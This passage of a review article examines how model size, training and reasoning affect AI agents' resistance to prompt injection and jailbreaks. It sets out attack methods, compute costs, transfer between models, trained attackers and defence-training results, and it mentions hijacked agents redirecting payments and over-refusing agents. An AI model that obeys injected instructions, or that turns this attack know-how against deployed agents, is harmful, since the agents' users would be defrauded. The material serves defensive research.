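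Software outside the model was a more effective defence. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

The standard attack requires inserting false turns into a conversation, which someone who plants an email usually can't do. But the attack also worked when the examples were labelled "Question" and "Answer", a format that would fit in an ordinary document. A larger model might therefore pick up a harmful pattern from a shorter file than a smaller model would need, though none of these studies tested that on an agent.

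### Counting the compute in an attack

An attack success rate doesn't show how hard the attacker had to work. In June 2026, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, proposed measuring that effort as computational pressure, the total number of arithmetic operations an attack uses, averaged over the harmful requests in a test. They estimate the cost of running a model once as:

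operations ≈ 2 · N · L

N is the model's parameter count and L is the number of tokens it processes. An attack's total compute is the sum of the compute used by every model involved, including the target, any model that writes the attacks, and an 8B judge that checks each reply. Calculating gradients takes extra compute. An attack stops at its first success or after ten steps.

The study compared three attacks on 200 harmful requests. JailBroken picks one of eight ready-made jailbreak prompts at random for each try. PAIR has a 7B model rewrite the prompt after each failure. GCG tries 128 possible changes to a short string of tokens at every step and runs the target model again for each change.

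The main size comparison used three Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the compute, in trillions of operations, that an attack needed to succeed on at least half of the requests, followed by its success rate after up to ten steps.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

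The cost rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for JailBroken from the smallest model to the largest. The final success rate barely changed for JailBroken and PAIR. It fell for GCG but remained high, at 73%.

Most of the 20-fold increase in compute comes from running a larger model. The 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters as the 0.5B one, so each GCG step takes nearly 15 times as much compute even if the larger model is no harder to jailbreak. The rest comes from the extra steps the attack needed. Howe and colleagues' measurements of attack compute have the same limitation, since they also include the extra compute that a larger model needs for each step.

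JailBroken runs the target only once per try, so the judge accounts for much more of its compute. Even ten replies from the 0.5B model would take only about 3 trillion operations by the study's formula, well below the reported 8.2 trillion. Most of the rest must come from the judge, which is the same size for every target, and this fixed amount makes the increase look small. The exact split is unclear because the reply lengths given for the judge imply more compute than the published totals allow. An attacker who could tell at a glance whether an attack had worked wouldn't need the judge. The attack would then take even less compute, although the relative increase would be larger.

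Repeated tries explain why the final success rates stayed so close. If each try works half the time on one model and a quarter of the time on another, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed 99.9% of the time on the first model and 94% on the second. Pal allowed one try per request and found a gap of nearly 20 points between the same 0.5B and 7B Qwen models. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed ten and found a gap of 5 points. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but an advantage on a single try protects a model less against someone who can keep trying.

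Training affected JailBroken's success rate more than model size did. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu 3, an 8B model, saved at successive stages of training. JailBroken succeeded on 100% of requests before any instruction training, 50% after the model had learned from example answers, 67% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 90% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Across Qwen2.5 models spanning a 15-fold range of size, JailBroken's success rate varied by only 5 percentage points.

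The study tested no model larger than 8B parameters, and it ran GCG for only ten steps, which is very few. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* ran the same method for 800. With more steps, GCG's success rate on the 7B model could be higher than 73%.

### What a higher cost is worth

A 20-fold increase in cost is weaker protection than it sounds because the starting cost was tiny. A GCG run over all 200 requests took Ehghaghi and colleagues between 3 and 10 hours on a single graphics card, depending on the model, or about one to three minutes per request. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, attacking the slowest model would cost around 5 cents per request.

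The protection also shrinks as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a 20-fold increase in the cost of an attack would be offset in about nine years, and a 2.8-fold increase in about three. Better attack methods could offset either increase sooner.

Reuse matters even more for prompt injection, because the attacker can write one email and send it to many people. The owner of each agent then pays for the compute used to read it. If sending the emails costs almost nothing, the attacker's cost for each successful hijack is:

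cost per hijack ≈ D / (n · p)

Suppose an attack costs $20 to develop, reaches 100,000 agents and works on 1% of them. Each of the 1,000 hijacks then costs the attacker 2 cents. If targeting a larger model raises the development cost to $400, each hijack still costs only 40 cents. Lowering the share of agents that obey the attack helps the defender more directly, because it reduces the number of people harmed.

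Attackers can also develop an attack on a small model and use it against a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to develop attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B, then tried them on Qwen3-8B. The transferred attacks worked on 15% of requests, and a larger budget did not raise that rate much.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* repeated this kind of test with prompt injections against agents. It took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and replayed them on other models. Some of the attacks were written for one task, and others were meant to work on many.

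| Target | One task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original target) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Larger Qwen3 models resisted the attacks better than the original target did, which is partly to be expected because the attacks were chosen for having worked on that target. But the 235B model still followed about a quarter of them. Changing model family made a bigger difference than increasing size, and GPT-5-mini did about as well as GPT-5, though it is cheaper. An agent moved to a larger model in the same family may still be exposed to attacks developed on the smallest one.

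### The attacker's strength relative to the target's

How well a model resists also depends on the attacker. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the safety training from 22 open models so that these would not refuse to act as attackers. The 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each harmful request, using four methods that imitate human attackers, including PAIR and TAP.

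They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. For most targets, the capability gap between the two models predicted the result well. To calculate it, they converted each score s to a logit, ln(s / (1 − s)), and subtracted the target's from the attacker's:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

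logit(success rate) ≈ 1.73 · gap − 0.79

The two numbers in the second equation are medians across targets. The success rates below come from putting example scores into the equations. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 38% | 71% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 82% | 7% |
| 82% | 82% | 31% |

The last two rows have the same target, but a stronger attacker raises the success rate from 7% to 31%. A rule that approved this model because of its parameter count would approve it in both cases. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

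The threshold would also not account for differences in safety training. Four early Llama models (the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3) were much harder to break than their scores predicted, but later Llama models were not. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training protected the early models, and note that the Llama 2 models also tended to refuse harmless requests.

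Some evidence suggests that the attacker's strength matters for agents too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested attacks meant to work across many tasks. When GPT-5 wrote these attacks instead of GPT-5-mini, their success rate rose from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5.

An attacker trained for the job, however, can be much more effective than its general capability suggests. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, and later work on prompt injection confirmed it. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trained an attacker with only 1.5B parameters and allowed it 260 trials for each combination of user task and attacker's goal. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to attack agents running on much stronger models. Training directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra failed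 because the attacker never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. They instead trained it against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. Given ten attempts at each of 560 test cases, the finished attacker succeeded at least once in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

The same 4B attacker's training also carried over to new models. It succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never faced in training. Against Muse-Spark-1.2, another new model, it succeeded in 35.5% of cases at first and 82.3% after further training.

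## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Injection training targets the step of the four-step formula that covers whether a model obeys an order it has read and understood. Every method shows the model untrusted text containing an order, then trains it towards the response it would have given without the order. The methods differ in who writes the attacks and how they correct the model, and most of their weaknesses come from those two choices. This training matters for the question of size because a flagship model that resists orders in planted emails might do so because it has more parameters or because it has had more of this training.

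### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy and trained models to follow it using two kinds of example. In the first, instructions from different levels are compatible. If the system prompt asks for answers in Spanish and the user asks for a poem, the model learns to write a Spanish poem. In the second, a lower-ranking instruction conflicts with a higher one, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. The researchers put every instruction in a tool result in the second group. For the poisoned inbox, the model would learn to write a summary that still lists the deadline.

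This rule is easy to train on but doesn't suit jobs like the one in Liao and colleagues' tests, where the user wants the agent to follow steps from a forum.

A model can also learn the ranking and still be easy to hijack. *PISmith* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, the most easily swayed model in the Wharton grading study, had this training. So did gpt-oss 20B. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked that model on 40 AgentDojo cases in *PIPETTE*. Their strongest attack was a genetic search, which keeps a varied pool of injections and creates new ones from those that come closest to working. It hijacked the agent in 92.5% of the cases within 248 attempts per case, although the model writing the injections had only 4B parameters.

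### Showing the model a better response

The most direct form of injection training is imitation. A developer records what the agent does with a clean inbox, plants an attack in one of the emails, and trains the agent to repeat the recorded actions. When He et al. trained Llama-3.1-8B this way with one set of attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.2% to 15.5%. They suspect this happened because the recording shows only one correct path and gives no feedback when the agent leaves it. An agent trained this way can learn to stop whenever a document contains anything phrased as an order.

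SecAlign uses pairs of responses instead. Both answer the same poisoned input, but one does what the user asked and the other does what the attacker asked. Training then minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))])

P is a response's probability under the model in training, and P₀ is its probability under the original model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2 (about 0.69). The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

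The loss measures only the gap between the two responses. If the probability of the good response drops from 0.20 to 0.15 while that of the bad one drops from 0.60 to 0.01, the loss improves even though the model has become less likely to do what the user wanted.

A bigger weakness is the narrow range of attacks used in training. SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, which applies the method to Llama models, build their training examples from templates or hand-designed injections, but attackers can use others. Yang and colleagues more than tripled the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign by rewriting attacks to blend into a workflow. Using the genetic search, He and colleagues hijacked the 8B version in 5 of 40 cases and the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B in 7, a difference that could easily be chance. The trained version also completed fewer user tasks during these attacks (17.5% against 32.5%).

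A newer method, SecOPD, has the agent generate its own response to the poisoned input, then trains it to respond more like a teacher model that sees the same input without the attack. On Qwen3.6-27B, this cut the genetic search attack's success rate from 70% to 30%, but ordinary task completion also fell from 93.8% to 84.5%.

### Rewarding the outcome

Reinforcement learning lets the agent try a whole task and scores the result. The version that He and colleagues describe uses this reward:

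reward = U · (1 − A)

U is 1 if the agent finished the user's task, A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's task, and each is 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 only if it finishes the user's task and ignores the attack. Including U should discourage the model from avoiding attacks by refusing to work.

The reward gives the agent only partial feedback. An agent that quits halfway gets the same 0 as one that sends the attacker a file, so the score doesn't show which mistake the agent made, or where. Training with this reward alone cut the rate at which Qwen3-4B fell for one unfamiliar attack from 46.2% to 3.6%, while its ordinary task completion dropped by about two points. Llama-3.1-8B's task completion dropped by about five points when trained on the same examples and by up to 14 when trained on others.

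To give more detailed feedback, He and colleagues scored individual tokens as well. After the agent has acted, the training program adds a note to its context that points out the attack and tells it to ignore the order. It measures how likely each token of the agent's response would have been with that note, then repeats the measurement with a note telling the agent to follow the order:

token score = log(P(token | told to ignore) / P(token | told to follow))

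A token scores positive if it belongs to doing the user's task and negative if it belongs to the attack. Tokens can be scored this way only in training, where the developer knows which text is the attack. This scoring, combined with practice in checking whether each planned tool call served the user's request, removed the loss of skill at ordinary tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks before training and 64.9% after, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 40.2% to 41.2%.

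### An attacker that trains with the defender

Reinforcement learning can also produce the attacks. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an attacking model and a group of defending models train together in simulated workplaces. Each workplace specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email body, part of a file or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. The attacker is rewarded for causing a failure, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods.

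OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The resulting attacker could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. In a copy of the Arena, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers had succeeded in 13%. After practicing on a simulation, it also took over a live vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office, cutting prices and cancelling another customer's order.

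OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the flagship version, Sol, now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. Indirect injections, which are hidden in emails, files and web pages, worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives them an average success rate of 3.77% against Sol in OpenAI's tests.

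Training against an attacker protects best against that attacker. OpenAI's models have become better at resisting the GPT-Red attacker with each release, but Yin and colleagues' 4B attacker still beat GPT-5.6-Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, within ten attempts in nearly half of its test cases. Models that seem to resist a fixed list of attacks can do even worse against a trained attacker. In *PISmith*, every fixed attack failed against GPT-5-nano, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached a 95% success rate. Extra attempts may explain part of that difference, since the results for trained attackers covered up to ten attempts and those for fixed attacks covered only one.

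### Many copies of the same attack

Rewarding an automated attacker for success gives it little incentive to find a second trick once one works. He et al. tested how this affects models trained to resist such attacks. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against an unprotected model on 560 practice tasks. They then trained one copy of the model on all of RL-Hammer's successful attacks and another on all of PISmith's. Finally, they attacked both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three methods not used in the training.

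The last two columns show the highest of the three success rates, first for models trained with reinforcement learning and then for models trained to imitate clean runs. The third tool, PIPETTE, is He and colleagues' own.

| Target and attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Attacks collected | Worst case, reinforcement | Worst case, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
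| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke more practice tasks than RL-Hammer and collected more attacks on both models. But agents trained on its larger collection were easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons.

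The sample is small. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the widest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other gaps are one or two tasks each. He and colleagues also picked tasks on which simple attacks already beat an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so these rates are for known weak spots. The study compares two collections of attacks, so it doesn't show that training an agent on the larger one leaves it worse off than no training.

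The attacks themselves are better evidence of repetition. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They condensed thousands of these descriptions into a short list of recurring strategies, such as claiming the user's task is already finished. A language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from an unrelated collection.

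This rating should have risen as a tool's collection grew if the tool kept finding new strategies. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two rounds. Both tools contain checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the tool could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

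PIPETTE gives the attacker an extra reward for novelty:

novelty reward = A · (1 − E)

A is 1 if the attack worked, and E is how well the strategies already on the list explain it. A reworded version of a listed strategy has an E near 1 and gets almost no reward. With this reward, the ratings eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B, and training on the resulting attacks gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, so variety may not fully explain its success. But PISmith's results show that having many attacks isn't enough, so a developer's claim to have trained on thousands of them means little without a measure of how much they differ.

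### What developers report for current models

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. The rates depend heavily on the setting and on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with added safeguards. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Attacks must therefore succeed almost immediately in some scenarios and fail all 200 times in others.

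Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares three current tiers, of which Sonnet 5 is the cheapest and Mythos 5 the most capable. Mythos 5 also represents Fable 5 here, because Anthropic releases each model of this class in two forms. Fable is the form for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

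The models used extended thinking in every test below. The figures in brackets show results with Anthropic's added safeguards, which check tool results for injected instructions and, in the browser test, also block dangerous tool calls.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena follow-up: at least one success in 15 attempts | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Coding: 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 0.31% (0.09%) | 0.56% (0.18%) | 0.45% (0.41%) |
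| Computer use: 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 2.25% (1.46%) | 0.54% (0.25%) | 0.82% (0.46%) |
| Browser: 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | 0.93% (0%) | 3.70% (0%) | 29.7% (0%) |

Without added safeguards, the most capable model didn't come first in any of the four tests. The cheapest model did best in two, and Opus 5 did best in the other two.

The coding results are too close to rank the tiers with confidence. Attacks succeeded about 25, 45 and 36 times in 8,000 attempts, which covered only 40 scenarios. On Mythos 5, attacks succeeded in 8 of those scenarios without safeguards and 11 with them, which shows how much the counts can vary. The coding attacker had also trained on earlier models, so all three models may look safer than they would against an attacker trained on them.

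Attacks succeeded at least once in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios on Mythos 5 but in only 9 on Sonnet 5, a gap far too wide to be chance. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, but a change in training is a plausible cause, because Mythos 5's rate is close to the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced. With the safeguards on, no browser attack worked on any of the three models, so the choice of tier made no difference in that test.

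OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three tiers: the flagship Sol, the lower-cost Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Anthropic ran all three on the Arena follow-up, which replays 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The GPT-6 figures below, restated as failure rates, come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which took them from a blog's reading of OpenAI's October system card.

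| Test | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's indirect tests, average per attempt | 2.94% | 3.32% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6, Arena follow-up, at least one success in 15 attempts | 43.9% | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-6, OpenAI's indirect tests | 4.20% | — | 2.87% |

The cheapest GPT-5.6 model came out slightly ahead in OpenAI's own tests, but the flagship came out well ahead in the Arena follow-up. The number of attempts explains why the second row is so much higher, but not why the order reverses. OpenAI's tests may resemble the attacks it uses in training, which all three tiers may have learned to resist. The Arena attacks came from human competitors and may have been less familiar. If so, larger models might keep more of their resistance on unfamiliar attacks. That would match what Howe and colleagues saw when they moved the attack to a new place in the prompt, but nobody has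 tested this explanation on these models.

In the GPT-6 generation, Sol also did better than Luna in OpenAI's tests, but Sol is no longer the top model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's most capable broad release and as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but leaves the figures to the full system card. OpenAI released GPT-6.2, the successor to both GPT-6 models, in November.

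Comparisons between developers are less reliable than comparisons among one developer's models. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% on the Arena follow-up is a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and tested the others through public services that may include them. Anthropic also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because that model took part in the competition that supplied the attacks, which gave attackers a chance to tailor their text to it.

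### Does size help the training, or do flagships get more of it?

When a flagship model looks safer, this may be because its size helps it learn more from training against injection, or because its developer gave it more of that training.

Howe and colleagues' results with classifiers give the first explanation some support, and Nguyen and colleagues' results with two sizes of Meta SecAlign give it weaker support. OpenAI also expects capability to help. It predicts that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human agent, but cautions that using one isn't always feasible or affordable.

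The main evidence for the second is how far training can move a model whose size stays the same. He and colleagues applied their full method to three models from different families and ran the genetic search before and after:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% before, 41.2% after | 17.5% | 2.5% |
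| gpt-oss 20B | 50.5% before, 49.5% after | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.8% before, 92.8% after | 70.0% | 5.0% |

Before training, the smallest model looked by far the safest, probably because it was the least able to carry out an attack. Training cut the attack success rate by 86% to 93% in all three models. The larger models showed no sign of gaining much more from it, but the final rates are based on only one, four and two hijacks in 40 cases per model. Distinguishing a true rate of 2.5% from one of 10% would take about 160 cases per model. The models also come from different families, so He and colleagues compare defences only within the same model.

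The system cards also suggest that training affects resistance to prompt injection. Attack success in the browser test fell by a factor of more than eight between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which are in the same tier. Sonnet 5 did better in that test than Mythos 5, which is in a higher tier, so some other difference, most likely in training, can outweigh any advantage a higher tier brings.

None of this shows that developers neglect their small models. An attacker like GPT-Red is expensive to build, but it can write attacks for every tier, and each training example takes less compute to process in a small model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it divided the GPT-Red training among Sol, Terra and Luna. A small model may also inherit some resistance from a flagship through distillation, which would hide a difference in direct training. On present evidence, differences in training are clearly large enough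 to produce the gaps between tiers. It is plausible that the training works better in larger models, but the measurements supporting this are limited.

An experiment could separate the two by varying size and training independently. A developer would take several sizes from one family, give each size several different amounts of injection training, and fit the results to an equation such as this:

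logit(attack success) = a − b · log N − c · log(1 + D) − d · log N · log(1 + D)

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of injection-training examples. The coefficient b measures the effect of size without injection training, c measures the effect of training, and d measures whether the same training works better on a larger model. A good start would be to repeat He and colleagues' procedure on Qwen3 at 4B, 14B and 32B, develop new attacks against each trained model, and check that every model can carry out the attacker's tasks when a user asks.

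The answer may still depend on whether the experiment trains models on the same number of examples or with the same amount of compute. Howe and colleagues found that larger models did better with equal examples, while smaller ones did better with equal compute.

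## Reasoning before acting

An agent's owner can switch reasoning, also called thinking, on or off in some models. Unlike injection training, this can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning keeps its size, family and training the same. Reasoning adds no parameters, but it increases inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs.

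### How reasoning can help or hurt

Without reasoning first, the email assistant may call the tool that hides the deadline as soon as it reads the marketing message. Reasoning gives it a chance to note that the user asked only for urgent emails and that the order came from a stranger.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a model checking whether to ignore a piece of text before it answers. The researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model a multiplication problem and told it to ignore a marked block of text, which contained 22 examples meant to make it answer "42". The model considered answering 42, noticed that the examples were inside the block, and worked out the correct answer, 3,498.

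They also explain why reasoning has limits. A model needs to tell the parts of its context apart, have a rule for handling them, know that rule and apply it to the case. Their results concern only the last step. A model that mistakes an email for the user's words can reason at length and still obey it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking agent that mistook the planted instruction for a note from the user, wavered, and then redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker's account.

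Reasoning can also make an agent better at carrying out an attack, and it gives attackers more text to influence. In the Arena, planting fake reasoning steps was the most successful of 27 attack strategies. It worked in 4.3% of about 13,900 attempts, compared with 3.2% of attempts across all strategies. Most of the models tested ran with thinking off, so Dziemian and colleagues can't say whether the strategy works as well on models that are thinking. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) found that the effect of marking injected text as thought depends on the target model. Fortune (2025) reports a jailbreak study in which padding the reasoning with harmless content raised attack success from 27% to 80% or more.

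### Reasoning on and off in b³ and the Arena

For the b³ benchmark, Bazinska and colleagues ran 13 models twice, once with a moderate amount of reasoning and once with reasoning off or at its minimum. Most became clearly more secure with reasoning, and only two, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano, became less secure. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, though the 13 models come from only four developers and all faced the same attacks.

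Bazinska and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only above a certain model size, since the two exceptions are the smallest versions in their ranges. Two models are weak evidence for a minimum size, and neither has a published parameter count. The two models also didn't fail for lack of reasoning. GPT-5 Nano wrote an average of 3,656 reasoning tokens per request, the most of any model with a reported count, while the more secure Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 447.

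The benchmark may also overstate the benefit for agents. It tests a single response, so it mostly doesn't measure how much better reasoning makes an agent at completing a long attack. The result contradicts the conclusions of ART, the earlier public competition.

In the Arena's replay test of 2,449 attacks, attacks succeeded on Kimi K2 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. The 5-point difference has a margin of error of about ±2.6 points if the attacks are treated as independent, but the true margin is wider because many attacks were close copies of one another. The test is also biased against the thinking version, because some attacks were included for having already succeeded against it.

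But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turning thinking on. Bazinska and colleagues list Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking as separate models, so differences in training may account for some or all of the gap. Dziemian and colleagues say only that thinking may have helped, and plan to test models with and without it in their next competition.

### OpenAI's tests with more inference compute

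Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training either model against the attacks. In the arithmetic tests, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

The attack success rate sometimes rose before it fell as the model reasoned more. With very little reasoning, the model could not follow the attacker's instruction to multiply by 7, so the attack failed. With a little more reasoning the attack could succeed, and with more still the model could reject it. Small models show the same security by incompetence, but here it went away with more reasoning while the parameters stayed fixed.

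In the test closest to prompt injection, the model received a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted orders to output the word "COMPROMISED". More reasoning cut attack success to zero in most settings, even when the page contained several such orders. A harder version with a series of web results showed the same pattern. However, the model only had to write an answer, with no mailbox or payment tool to misuse, and the planted order was easy to recognize as irrelevant to the question.

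The benefit was less clear when the rules were open to interpretation. An automated attacker that rewrote harmful requests kept succeeding within a few attempts, no matter how much the model reasoned. Forty human testers needed an average of 22.6 attempts per successful jailbreak of o1-preview at the highest of five reasoning levels, compared with 11.0 at the lowest. The averages for the three levels in between were nearly the same (15.6 to 16.8), and each average comes from only 20 successful prompts.

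Setting a high reasoning level also doesn't guarantee useful reasoning. One attack got the model to reason less, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on the larger o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, at every reasoning level except the lowest. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops in those cases.

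### Visible reasoning and tool calls

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated part of this work on 12 open models with 7B to 32B parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a token limit or adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop early. To test prompt injection, they hid an unrelated instruction in a passage of data and counted how often the model ignored the instruction.

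Their results mostly support the original finding. When they raised the limit from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. The prompts told the models not to follow instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues credit the gain mainly to models applying that rule when they had more tokens to use. Refusal of openly harmful requests barely changed.

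Their objection concerns what happens before the final answer. If other people can see the reasoning, each extra token is another chance for it to contain something harmful. With a minimum risk p per token, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is:

P(at least one) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

For an illustrative p of 1 in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the injection test, the share of R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning that was free of such text fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose.

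That drop is weak evidence about whether agents get hijacked. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker usually cares about the final output, and a model might write out an injected instruction while rejecting it. Visible reasoning is a more direct danger when an agent holds a password or another secret, because an attacker can get the secret just by reading the reasoning.

Tool calls made during reasoning are more relevant. An email assistant could mark the deadline email as read halfway through its reasoning, then conclude too late that it shouldn't have. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could write calls inside their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 87% of the time when the limit was 8,000. Some of this drop may occur because longer reasoning leaves more room to write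 a call. The models had no real tools, and Wu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Neither they nor Zaremba and colleagues tested a complete agent.

### The same agents with thinking on and off

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues compared agents with thinking on and off. They replayed AgentDojo tasks up to the moment when the agent first read the injected text, then let it continue several times in each mode. They counted an attack as successful if the agent then took a harmful action using the attacker's details, even if it didn't complete the attacker's whole task.

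| Model | Tasks | Attack success, thinking off | Attack success, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Banking, Slack, workspace, travel | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking, Slack | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking, Slack | 62% | 80% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |

Thinking made both Qwen3 models safer but made Gemini and Nemotron easier to hijack. The banking tests used 117 starting points, so the margin of error on each difference is at most about 11 percentage points, and chance is unlikely to explain the large changes in either direction. Nemotron may have become easier to hijack partly because thinking made it more skilled, if without thinking it often failed to make the tool calls the attacker wanted.

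The effect of thinking also depended on the type of attack. On banking tasks, thinking cut attack success on Qwen3-8B by 22 points when the planted text was written as if it came from the user. With each of two other attacks, it cut success by only 7 points, a drop small enough to be chance.

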